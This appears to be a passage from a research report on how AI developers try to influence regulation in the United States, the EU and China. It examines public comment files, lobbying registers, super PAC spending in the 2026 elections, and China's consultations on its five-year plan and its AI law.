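Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. Their figures count against one version of it, in which companies overwhelm officials with research. But the figures leave the role of sheer volume, which is central to Wagner's argument, largely untested, because the researchers held length constant and left out appended reports and other extra attachments. A company that filed 80 pages of engineering detail without a single citation would score very low on their measure and could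 still overwhelm the official who had to read it.

Companies may also have innocent reasons for citing little. A company that describes its own system may have no outside source to cite, and supporters of the expertise account want regulators to hear this first-hand knowledge. Tran and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that companies leave the legal argument to their trade associations, which cited over three times as many legal sources. If so, counting the two groups separately makes the industry's contribution look less well sourced than it is.

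Businesses were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses, produced 55 percent of all such citations. Preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 39 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a subject for further study.

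The number of comments from each side does not show how much influence that side has, because it depends partly on how the government seeks comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in three countries and finds that the mix of respondents varied considerably with the government's outreach and the consultation's design. In Australia, 161 individuals and 106 firms responded.

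### Whether agencies act on comments

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether comments change American regulations. According to a review by Tran and colleagues, early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors later found that agencies do respond to comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, influence final rules more than others do. Mass campaigns of near-identical letters seem to have little effect.

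An agency may respond to a comment without conceding anything to the commenter. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this because they want a record that will stand up in court, and that answering an objection helps them do what they had planned.

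Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe organised interests that file enormous comments, apparently aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. A company and an agency in a long exchange may therefore be preparing for court, with neither expecting to persuade the other.

Love's figure also means that about a third of the citations accompanied a change to the rule. It does not show whether the comment caused the change, or whether the change made the rule stricter or weaker. It also excludes any case in which an agency acted on a comment without citing it.

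*When Will They Listen?*, a study of regulations with large economic effects, counts issues instead of citations. Agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter asked only for clearer wording, and much less often when a commenter asked for a substantive change. They answered legal objections in detail but rarely changed policy because of them. This looks more like technical advice than capture, although a clarification can matter a great deal. For example, if a draft required tests on "all models" and the final rule clarified that this meant models on public sale, the rule would no longer cover systems that a developer uses only internally.

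To find out who wins, a researcher has to compare what each side wanted with what it got, which is the second level of proof. *Policy Influence* does this for a random sample of American rules by grouping commenters into lobbying coalitions and recording whether each coalition got the outcome it sought.

Researchers cannot yet compare comments with final regulations for most federal AI policy, because many of the proposals and requests in Tran and colleagues' collection have not led to a regulation. The evidence that businesses have extra influence on regulations comes from other subjects and may not hold for frontier AI.

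### From general patterns to a particular rule

The interviews, the news reports and the European consultation all suggest that companies mostly want lighter or more flexible duties, and that few ask for no rules. They also suggest that companies put much of their effort into influencing how officials think about AI, well before specific clauses are debated. The evidence for this second point is less independent than it appears, because Wei's interviewees were shown a list that included agenda-setting, Birhane and colleagues had a category for it, and Leach set out to look for it.

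One of Wei's interviewees, a policy executive at a European think tank, thought that the period before a law is drafted may matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. If that is correct, the comment file opens too late to record some of the most important influence.

None of these studies covers China. Birhane and colleagues searched for news about American, British and EU policy, and the other teams relied mainly on American or European material. Without a public comment file, an outside researcher could not repeat Tran and colleagues' analysis on the CAC's rules. A sample of Chinese news reports would be even harder to interpret than one from Reuters, because the state controls the press. Interviews could fill part of the gap if officials and company staff were willing to talk.

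Even a perfect study of this kind would produce only an average across hundreds of regulations, which cannot explain why a testing requirement disappeared from one bill. To find out why, researchers need the successive drafts, the dates of the requests, the positions of everyone else who commented on the same clause, and some record of why officials made the change.

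## Lobbying registers and election spending

Spending records are more exact than interviews or news reports because they list an amount, a payer and a date. But they don't show whether the spending influenced policy. Companies can hire lobbyists who persuade no one, or help elect a friendly legislator who never votes on an AI bill. In the United States, much of the recent money has gone into the fight over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws.

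### What the registers record

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies with their own lobbyists report to Congress every quarter. They state their total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, name the lobbyists, list the bills and subjects they worked on, and identify the chambers and agencies they contacted. They do not have to say which senator or official they met, when, or what they asked for. Companies on opposite sides of a proposed testing requirement could file almost identical reports. The register alone therefore rarely provides even the first level of proof, a record of what a company requested.

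US federal lobbying law does not require companies to disclose spending on advertising, grants to think tanks or appeals to the public. It also does not count an employee as a lobbyist if they spend less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for the company. Companies report state lobbying in separate state registers.

The EU's Transparency Register covers the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Companies estimate their lobbying costs once a year and report them in bands, so the figures are older and rougher than the American ones. The EU is more open than the United States about meetings. Commissioners, their advisers and, since January 2025, Commission managers publish the date and subject of each meeting with a lobbyist and the organisation's name. Members of the Parliament must also publish their scheduled meetings. An entry usually describes the subject in a few words,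 which may show that a company discussed the AI Act but not which article it wanted to change.

The EU register does not cover lobbying of national governments, although their ministers vote in the Council. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser to Mistral. A conversation between him and a minister in Paris would not appear in the register, even if it changed France's vote.

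### How much the companies spend

The latest figures for federal lobbying in the United States cover different periods, so the rows below are not directly comparable.

| Company | Latest figure | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million (third quarter of 2026) | Highest of the Big Tech companies that quarter |
| Google | About $6.5 million (first half of 2026) | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million (first half of 2026) | Similar to previous years |
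| Anthropic | $3.53 million (first half of 2026) | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million (first half of 2026) | Nearly doubled |
| Nvidia | Less than Anthropic (second quarter of 2026) | Part of a rising joint total with OpenAI and Anthropic |

Meta spent more on lobbying in those three months than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the previous six. The Meta figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The half-year figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

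The two younger companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, spent only $260,000 and $280,000 respectively on lobbying in 2023, according to MIT Technology Review. Anthropic spent about twelve times as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2023. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the three companies spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

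Published lobbying totals sometimes differ. POGO found that the three companies' spending rose 23 percent from the second quarter to the third, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending for the same quarter at $3.17 million, with Nvidia spending less than Anthropic. Both could be right only if OpenAI had spent very little. Double counting may explain the difference, because a company's own report already includes what it paid outside lobbying firms, and some tallies add the firms' reports on top.

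The totals also mix AI with other subjects. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first quarter of 2026, but those companies also lobby on competition, privacy and children's use of social media. In October 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023, including €10 million by Meta, €7 million by Microsoft and €4.5 million by Google. These EU figures also cover other subjects, so they don't show how much the companies spent on the AI Act.

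A spending total also doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed regulation. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, and it has publicly supported several state safety laws that other parts of the industry opposed. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

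### The campaign to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the moratorium. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed it in The New York Times. He argued that it was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

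Four of the largest companies in the world had asked for a moratorium on state AI regulation. Under the Senate's version, states that regulated AI risked losing federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress to oppose a moratorium. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican leaders were circulating new preemption language and hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in early December that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Congress left the preemption language out of the bill.

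President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. The order also put some broadband funding at risk for states with such laws. California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, called the Great American AI Act, would impose federal duties on the largest developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call also reported that a safety group complained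 the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone measure drawn from the earlier draft. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors want these to be uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state.

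| Attempt | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | May–July 2025 | Failed; the Senate removed it 99–1 |
| Preemption language for the defence bill | November–December 2025 | Failed; Congress left it out |
| Executive order against state AI laws | December 2025 | In force, but state laws remain valid unless a court or Congress overrides them |
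| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Pending |

These are a small part of the AI legislation before Congress. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers in September. By October, the American Action Forum, a think tank cited by POGO, had found at least 99. Bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under Democratic control.

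The companies all say they would prefer a national standard, but they disagree about whether to block state rules before a federal law replaces them. According to the Financial Times, Google, Microsoft and Meta wanted the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a federal safety law. OpenAI also asked the federal government that year for relief from state rules. Anthropic objected to removing state laws before Congress had written a replacement.

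The FRONTIER Act therefore differs in part from the moratorium. SB 53 lets a large developer publish its own safety framework, and the federal bill would add independent audits, making it stricter about outside checks. But states could lose the power to impose heavier duties. Whether the bill would weaken American safety rules overall depends partly on what the states would otherwise have passed.

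### The super PACs and their backers

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. It started with about $100 million and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. Stan's earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), said such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

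The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC financed by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake raised a large fund and spent it on advertisements against candidates who opposed the industry, to deter others from doing the same. According to The Argument, in 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, $10 million against the California Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against the New York congressman Jamaal Bowman, all of whom lost.

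Public First started a few months after Leading the Future in order to oppose it, and supports stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the nonprofit does not spend the money on elections. These donations include $20 million that Reuters reported in July 2026. Press reports often overlook this condition and describe Public First's campaign advertisements as Anthropic's. Still, a group that receives $20 million for its other work may find it easier to raise or free up money for elections.

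Meta has concentrated on state elections. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project for state races across the country and a separate committee for California. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections that year. Counts of spending on Congress don't include this money.

Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a company whose owners are hard to identify. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

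The total depends on whether it measures donations or spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and political nonprofits before the midterms. Stan, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races. Donations can also pay for staff, work outside those races, or later elections, so the $180 million figure does not measure how much was spent to reach voters.

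### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for his side, apparently because it includes other groups that favour stricter AI rules. Sledge gives a lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which is still over two fifths of their spending on primaries.

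Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, came second of five candidates to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent. The result did little to advance Leading the Future's policy, because Lasher was a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act and, Fortune reports, promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

Bores's loss does not show that Leading the Future's attack advertisements worked. His supporters outspent the super PAC by about two to one, so he should have won if money had decided the race. Opponents of the super PAC think its advertisements may have helped him. One said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the backlash had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores himself told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue. Both have an interest in that explanation, and neither could know how he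 would have done without the attacks.

Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". According to a press report republished by the advocacy group Encode, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy thought it was unlikely to run another negative campaign of this kind.

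Public First did not get the result it wanted either. Its backers spent more supporting Bores than his opponents spent against him, but he lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that the backers had hoped to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

Results in other primaries were mixed. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) found in March that the two industries had mostly lost in Illinois. In Utah, the White House had pressed Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He publicly defied the White House for months and won his state Senate race in June, Axios reported.

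### The November results

Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The table shows some of the races in which AI groups took a side. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

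| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), including from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
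| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican); $977,000 from You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
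| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports. Its own record was less clear-cut, since it helped unseat Evans in Colorado but most Republicans backed by either network lost. Sam Altman, whose company's president had helped finance Leading the Future, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

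Super PACs can make their results look much better by reporting how many of their candidates won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a crypto group that claimed victory in 86 of the 93 races it entered, about 92 percent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to losing candidates. Leading the Future also spent mainly on safe seats in the general election, so a high win rate would be weak evidence that it influenced voters.

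White thinks that crypto groups spend on safe seats partly to reward loyal politicians. If so, an AI company that does the same could gain access even when its advertisements change no votes, because the member may be more willing to take its calls. Federal records would not show that access.

The heavy losses may have had causes other than AI safety or AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to voters' anger about data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night, and Graham's opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". That dispute is mostly about the buildings' local effects, not whether developers should test their models. Wealthy donors with other interests also did badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists the defeat of Elon Musk's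 choice in Texas and of two billionaires who ran for office themselves. Democrats won both chambers that year, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

### Whether the money bought weaker rules

Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. Its AI example is President Trump's inaugural fund. Meta, Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million, as did Altman personally. The group describes the administration's later AI policies as "returns" on the industry's investment.

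The companies got access, and the December 2025 order matched their request for federal action against state laws. That satisfies the first two levels of proof, but the third is missing and there is a good alternative explanation. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal President Biden's AI order because it hindered innovation, months before anyone gave to the inaugural fund. An administration with that programme might have acted against state AI laws without any donations, as the state-direction account would predict. The donations may still have affected how quickly it acted or which state laws it opposed.

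In Congress, the companies have not reached the second level. Google and Microsoft each spend millions of dollars a year on lobbying, but the Senate voted almost unanimously to reject the moratorium they had asked for. Leading the Future's election money came after that vote, so it cannot explain the defeat, and it had not reversed the result by December 2026. Both of the bipartisan preemption proposals of 2026 would require audits of frontier developers, which SB 53 does not require. Some companies may accept audits in exchange for a national standard, but that would be a different deal from the one they sought in 2025.

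Leading the Future's election spending also prompted the creation of an opposing network, Public First, and together the two made a little-known state legislator a national symbol of AI regulation. Public First's spending shows that developers' money can support stricter rules as well as weaker ones. Anthropic would say it supports stricter rules for the sake of safety, while David Sacks would say it is trying to burden competitors, and the spending records are consistent with either explanation.

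Deterrence is harder to rule out. Fairshake's influence came largely from politicians' fear of becoming the next target, and if a legislator decides not to sponsor an AI bill because of the attacks on Bores, there is no record for researchers to count. That fear may now be weaker. Sherrod Brown, whom the crypto industry helped to defeat in 2024, won a Senate seat again in November even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him. The threat also did not silence everyone, since Lasher campaigned on AI safety while Leading the Future was spending millions against another supporter of the same law.

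## Consultations on national AI plans

China, the United States and the EU all held consultations on AI plans in 2025. These consultations take place before bills exist, while lobbying registers mostly record work on existing bills. Anyone can read what OpenAI or Google asked for in the United States, but Chinese state media usually report who attended a meeting and what the leader told them, not what each company requested.

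### How China drafted its five-year plan

A Chinese five-year plan sets priorities that ministries and local governments then turn into spending and rules. The 15th plan covers 2026 to 2030. The Communist Party first writes "recommendations" for the plan, and the government expands them into a detailed outline. Xi (2025), in *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, described how the Party drafted its part:

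1. In January 2025 the Party leadership decided to prepare the recommendations. It set up a drafting group under Xi Jinping and invited opinions from selected Party members and outsiders.
2. From late February, six research teams visited 12 provincial-level regions, while Party and state departments studied 35 topics.
3. Xi met regional leaders on 30 April. Premier Li Qiang then held separate meetings with the economic community, scientists and technologists, and grassroots representatives.
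4. From 20 May to 20 June, the public could comment online. People sent more than three million suggestions, which officials condensed into about 1,500.
5. On 4 August the leadership sent a draft to selected Party members, China's other legal parties and the leaders of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official body for private business.
6. The Party's Central Committee reviewed the text in October.

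Private business therefore had a formal place in the process, mainly through the federation. Xi reported that the drafters made 218 changes based on 452 opinions. He did not give the total number of opinions on the draft, so these figures don't show what share they accepted. He also did not identify which changes came from companies.

The government held a similar meeting on its outline in January 2026. Yan Junjie, chief executive of the AI developer MiniMax, was one of nine speakers at the symposium with Li Qiang, Zhang Yushuo reported in *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium*. The others included the head of the state electricity grid company, a choreographer and a badminton champion. According to the official account, the speakers praised the previous year's economic results and offered suggestions from their own fields.

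DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, notes that the resulting plan includes "trigger-based regulation", under which regulators let a technology develop and step in when concrete risks emerge. The plan also provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. A company that wanted fewer duties before release would welcome both. But no published request from Yan or any other founder matches these passages, so the claim that companies obtained these measures does not meet the first level of proof.

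The AI Plus policy has even less of a public record. The government introduced the slogan in its work report of March 2024, and the State Council approved the policy text at the end of July 2025 and issued it in August. The policy is mainly meant to spread AI through the economy. It also contains a promise to advance AI legislation and "optimise" the security assessment and filing systems, according to a summary by the newsletter Geopolitechs. "Optimising" these pre-release procedures could mean quicker approval, better tests or both, and the word alone does not show which of these companies or officials wanted.

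### Meetings with founders

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous abroad. The same day, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at Premier Li Qiang's symposium on the draft government work report, an annual statement of policy. Geopolitechs notes that he was the only participant from a company that develops large language models. The state broadcaster named the speakers and reported Li's views on fiscal policy, innovation and living standards at length, but did not report what Liang proposed or whether he mentioned regulation.

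Xi met a much larger group of entrepreneurs on 17 February. Fortune (2025) reported that six of them spoke, including the heads of Huawei, Xiaomi and the robot maker Unitree. Liang attended but did not speak. CGTN (2025), the state's international broadcaster, also identified Tencent's Pony Ma and Alibaba's Jack Ma in the footage. Their attendance showed that the leadership valued these companies, but it is weak evidence that the companies influenced safety requirements, because the meeting was officially about the private economy as a whole.

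Founders with seats in China's legislature or its political advisory body can make proposals more regularly, at the annual sessions in March. These proposals are the closest Chinese equivalent to an American company's public comment, although usually only summaries are published. In March 2025 Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi and a member of the legislature, proposed speeding up legislation against the misuse of AI to imitate people's faces and voices. Liu Qingfeng, the founder of the AI company iFlytek, called for measures against false information generated by models.

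Lei's proposal partly matched the measures requiring labels on AI-generated content that the CAC and other agencies issued later that month, but this does not show that he influenced them. The CAC had published its draft of the measures in September 2024, so Lei was supporting a policy that officials had already chosen. His request, which is on record, also shows that executives sometimes ask for stricter rules, though this one would fall largely on people who misuse the technology and on the platforms that carry the resulting content.

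### The duty to consult private companies

Chinese officials have ways to consult entrepreneurs other than inviting prominent founders. In its 2019 *国家发展改革委关于建立健全企业家参与涉企政策制定机制的实施意见*, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, told drafters to consult entrepreneurs on industry plans, policies and standards. The Private Economy Promotion Law has imposed a similar statutory duty since 20 May 2025.

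Article 45 of the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国民营经济促进法* (Private Economy Promotion Law, 2025) applies when state bodies make laws, regulations or major decisions closely related to business activity. They should "pay attention to" the opinions of companies, including private ones, and of industry associations. They must also give businesses any time they need to adjust before a new rule takes effect. An AI developer can now cite this second duty when it asks for a later start date, which is one aspect of a rule's strictness.

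The duty to consult is hard to enforce. The law allows officials to be disciplined if they issue policies without a required competition review, but has no specific penalty for failing to consult. A commentary on NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* page criticises the lack of concrete measures to hold the government to its obligations. The law's article on consultation also does not require officials to publish what companies told them. More consultation under this law could therefore increase companies' influence without making it easier to detect.

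### The AI law that has not arrived

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft AI law, but the plan of May 2025 did not. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) translates the replacement text as a promise to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Ministries would research and draft this legislation, and the Standing Committee would consider it when appropriate. The consultancy Trivium China concluded in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law had not become a higher priority.

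The wording of the plans became more ambitious in 2026. In March the Standing Committee promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, according to CGTN (2026). MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that in May the State Council pledged to speed up "comprehensive" legislation. Phoebe Zhang's *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean for future* called this the first confirmation that China was drawing up a comprehensive law, although the earlier plans had also referred to a draft.

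China had still not set a date for an AI bill. *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, notes the new wording in the legislature's own plan but lists no AI law among the year's principal bills. On 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, again promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the authorities have not published an official draft.

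Qiao-Franco and van Beek blame economic problems for the delay, but Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing quoted by Geopolitechs, explains it differently. She denies that the 2025 change made the law less important and argues that the government wants to coordinate a general AI law with narrower laws on data, algorithms and particular uses. She also points out that bills often leave legislative plans and return later, as the stamp tax law did before it passed. This makes the 2025 omission less remarkable, but it does not explain why officials dropped the bill that year.

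In a China Daily interview, two other legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, defend the policy of regulating specific problems first and passing a general law once courts, local governments and pilot schemes have produced enough experience. They also want legislators to concentrate for now on removing barriers to AI development, so their account includes the economic motive that Qiao-Franco and van Beek identify.

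The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as part of a longer cycle, in which the government cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, then entered a looser period as it tried to revive growth. DeepSeek's success later raised the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology, while the economy remained weak. The law's history only partly fits this cycle, since the draft first appeared in the plans during the looser period and disappeared from them four months after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. Still, weak growth gave officials a reason to hesitate even without lobbying from companies.

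There is no published request by a frontier developer to postpone the general AI law, and without an official draft, nobody outside government can check whether its contents changed. The claim that companies delayed the law therefore remains below the first level of proof. Companies may well have asked for a delay, however. A general law could bring heavier penalties than the CAC can impose through its own measures, and developers would have had many private opportunities to object.

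It is also unclear whether all companies would want a delay. Quan Heng, a member of the legislature who heads a Shanghai research academy, proposed an AI law that combined strict rules for high-risk systems with more research funding and tolerance for some errors. A developer might gain more from such a law than it would lose. In the meantime, developers must still follow existing rules. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that it was investigating three companies that had resumed generative AI services without approval or adequate security measures, Geopolitechs reported.

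According to the same article, some American companies have cited China's lack of a comprehensive AI law as a reason for the United States to avoid strict rules.

### The state as investor and customer

Companies that are partly owned by the state can reach officials without a symposium. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) studied company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, with cases including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and iFlytek. They found that the state usually holds a minority stake in private AI companies. It influences major decisions through board seats or special shares and leaves daily management to the founders. Local governments offer subsidies, tax breaks and grants to companies that pursue national goals.

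These ties give a company people to contact before a ministry drafts a rule. A city that has invested in an AI developer also loses money if a costly requirement damages the business, so its officials may side with the company against a national regulator. Cheng and Lim therefore argue that AI companies help shape the rules as well as follow them.

The same ties make open opposition risky, because a company can lose a subsidy, a contract or its standing with a shareholder. In 2020, officials stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group shortly after Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulators. Ma had largely kept out of sight since then, so his appearance at Xi's symposium attracted attention. Other founders would have noticed what happened to him, so the absence of public complaints about an AI rule is poor evidence that companies accept it.

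Companies' dependence on the state also has limits. In her account of state direction, Angela Zhang includes government data among the benefits the state gives the industry, but Cheng and Lim find that contracts and regulations restrict how companies may use it, and that companies often rely on their own or public data instead. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, depended less on state money in its early years than many competitors. Cheng and Lim also acknowledge that public documents cannot show every form of state influence, and they did not try to measure how often companies got what they wanted.

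### Requests for the American AI Action Plan

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in January 2025, three days after taking office. The White House invited comments in February, received more than 10,000 by mid-March and later published them. On 23 July it released the plan, which recommends over 90 federal actions. The table compares the plan with the main requests OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta submitted.

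| Subject | What the companies asked for | What the plan contained | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted federal relief from them | Agencies should limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules; no preemption | Partial |
| Copyright | OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted protection for training on copyrighted material | Nothing | No |
| Open models | Meta wanted support for models that anyone can download, and no export limits on them | Encouragement for open models | Largely |
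| Energy | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wanted more power and faster permits | Quicker environmental reviews and federal land for data centres | Yes |
| Government use | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wanted agencies to adopt AI faster | Easier procurement and wider use | Yes |
| Chip exports | Anthropic wanted tighter controls; Google warned of the burden on American cloud companies | Stricter enforcement, alongside a programme to export American AI to allies | Partial for both |
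| Model testing | Anthropic wanted the government to keep and expand its ability to test models for national security dangers | Federal evaluation of frontier models, in partnership with developers | Yes |
| Security at AI companies | Anthropic wanted closer work with intelligence agencies and stronger security standards | Cooperation with developers against hackers and insider threats | Partial |
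| Effects on jobs | Anthropic wanted better official data | Federal agencies to study AI's effect on the labour market | Yes |

The companies were most successful on electricity and government purchasing, which have little to do with safety requirements. The government also needed the least persuading on these issues. Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, two months before the submissions were due. In July 2024, a Commerce Department report under President Biden had already advised against restricting open models. These items reach the second level of proof, but the government's earlier positions explain them better than the companies' letters do.

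Three of the largest developers made a similar request on state laws and got much less than they wanted. Three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, the White House plan recommended only a funding condition, which it said should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. The companies failed more clearly on copyright, at least in the plan's text. Trump said in his speech that day that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article a model learns from, but the plan did not adopt that position.

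Model testing is the most interesting match, because a company asked for more government scrutiny of frontier models, including its own. The administration was openly sceptical of the word "safety" and renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, but it kept the centre's testing role. OpenAI also supported federal testing through a voluntary partnership, but wanted participating companies to get relief from state laws in return. Measured by the five aspects of strictness, the plan preserved a capable checker but created no duty to submit a model for testing, no penalty for refusing and no deadline.

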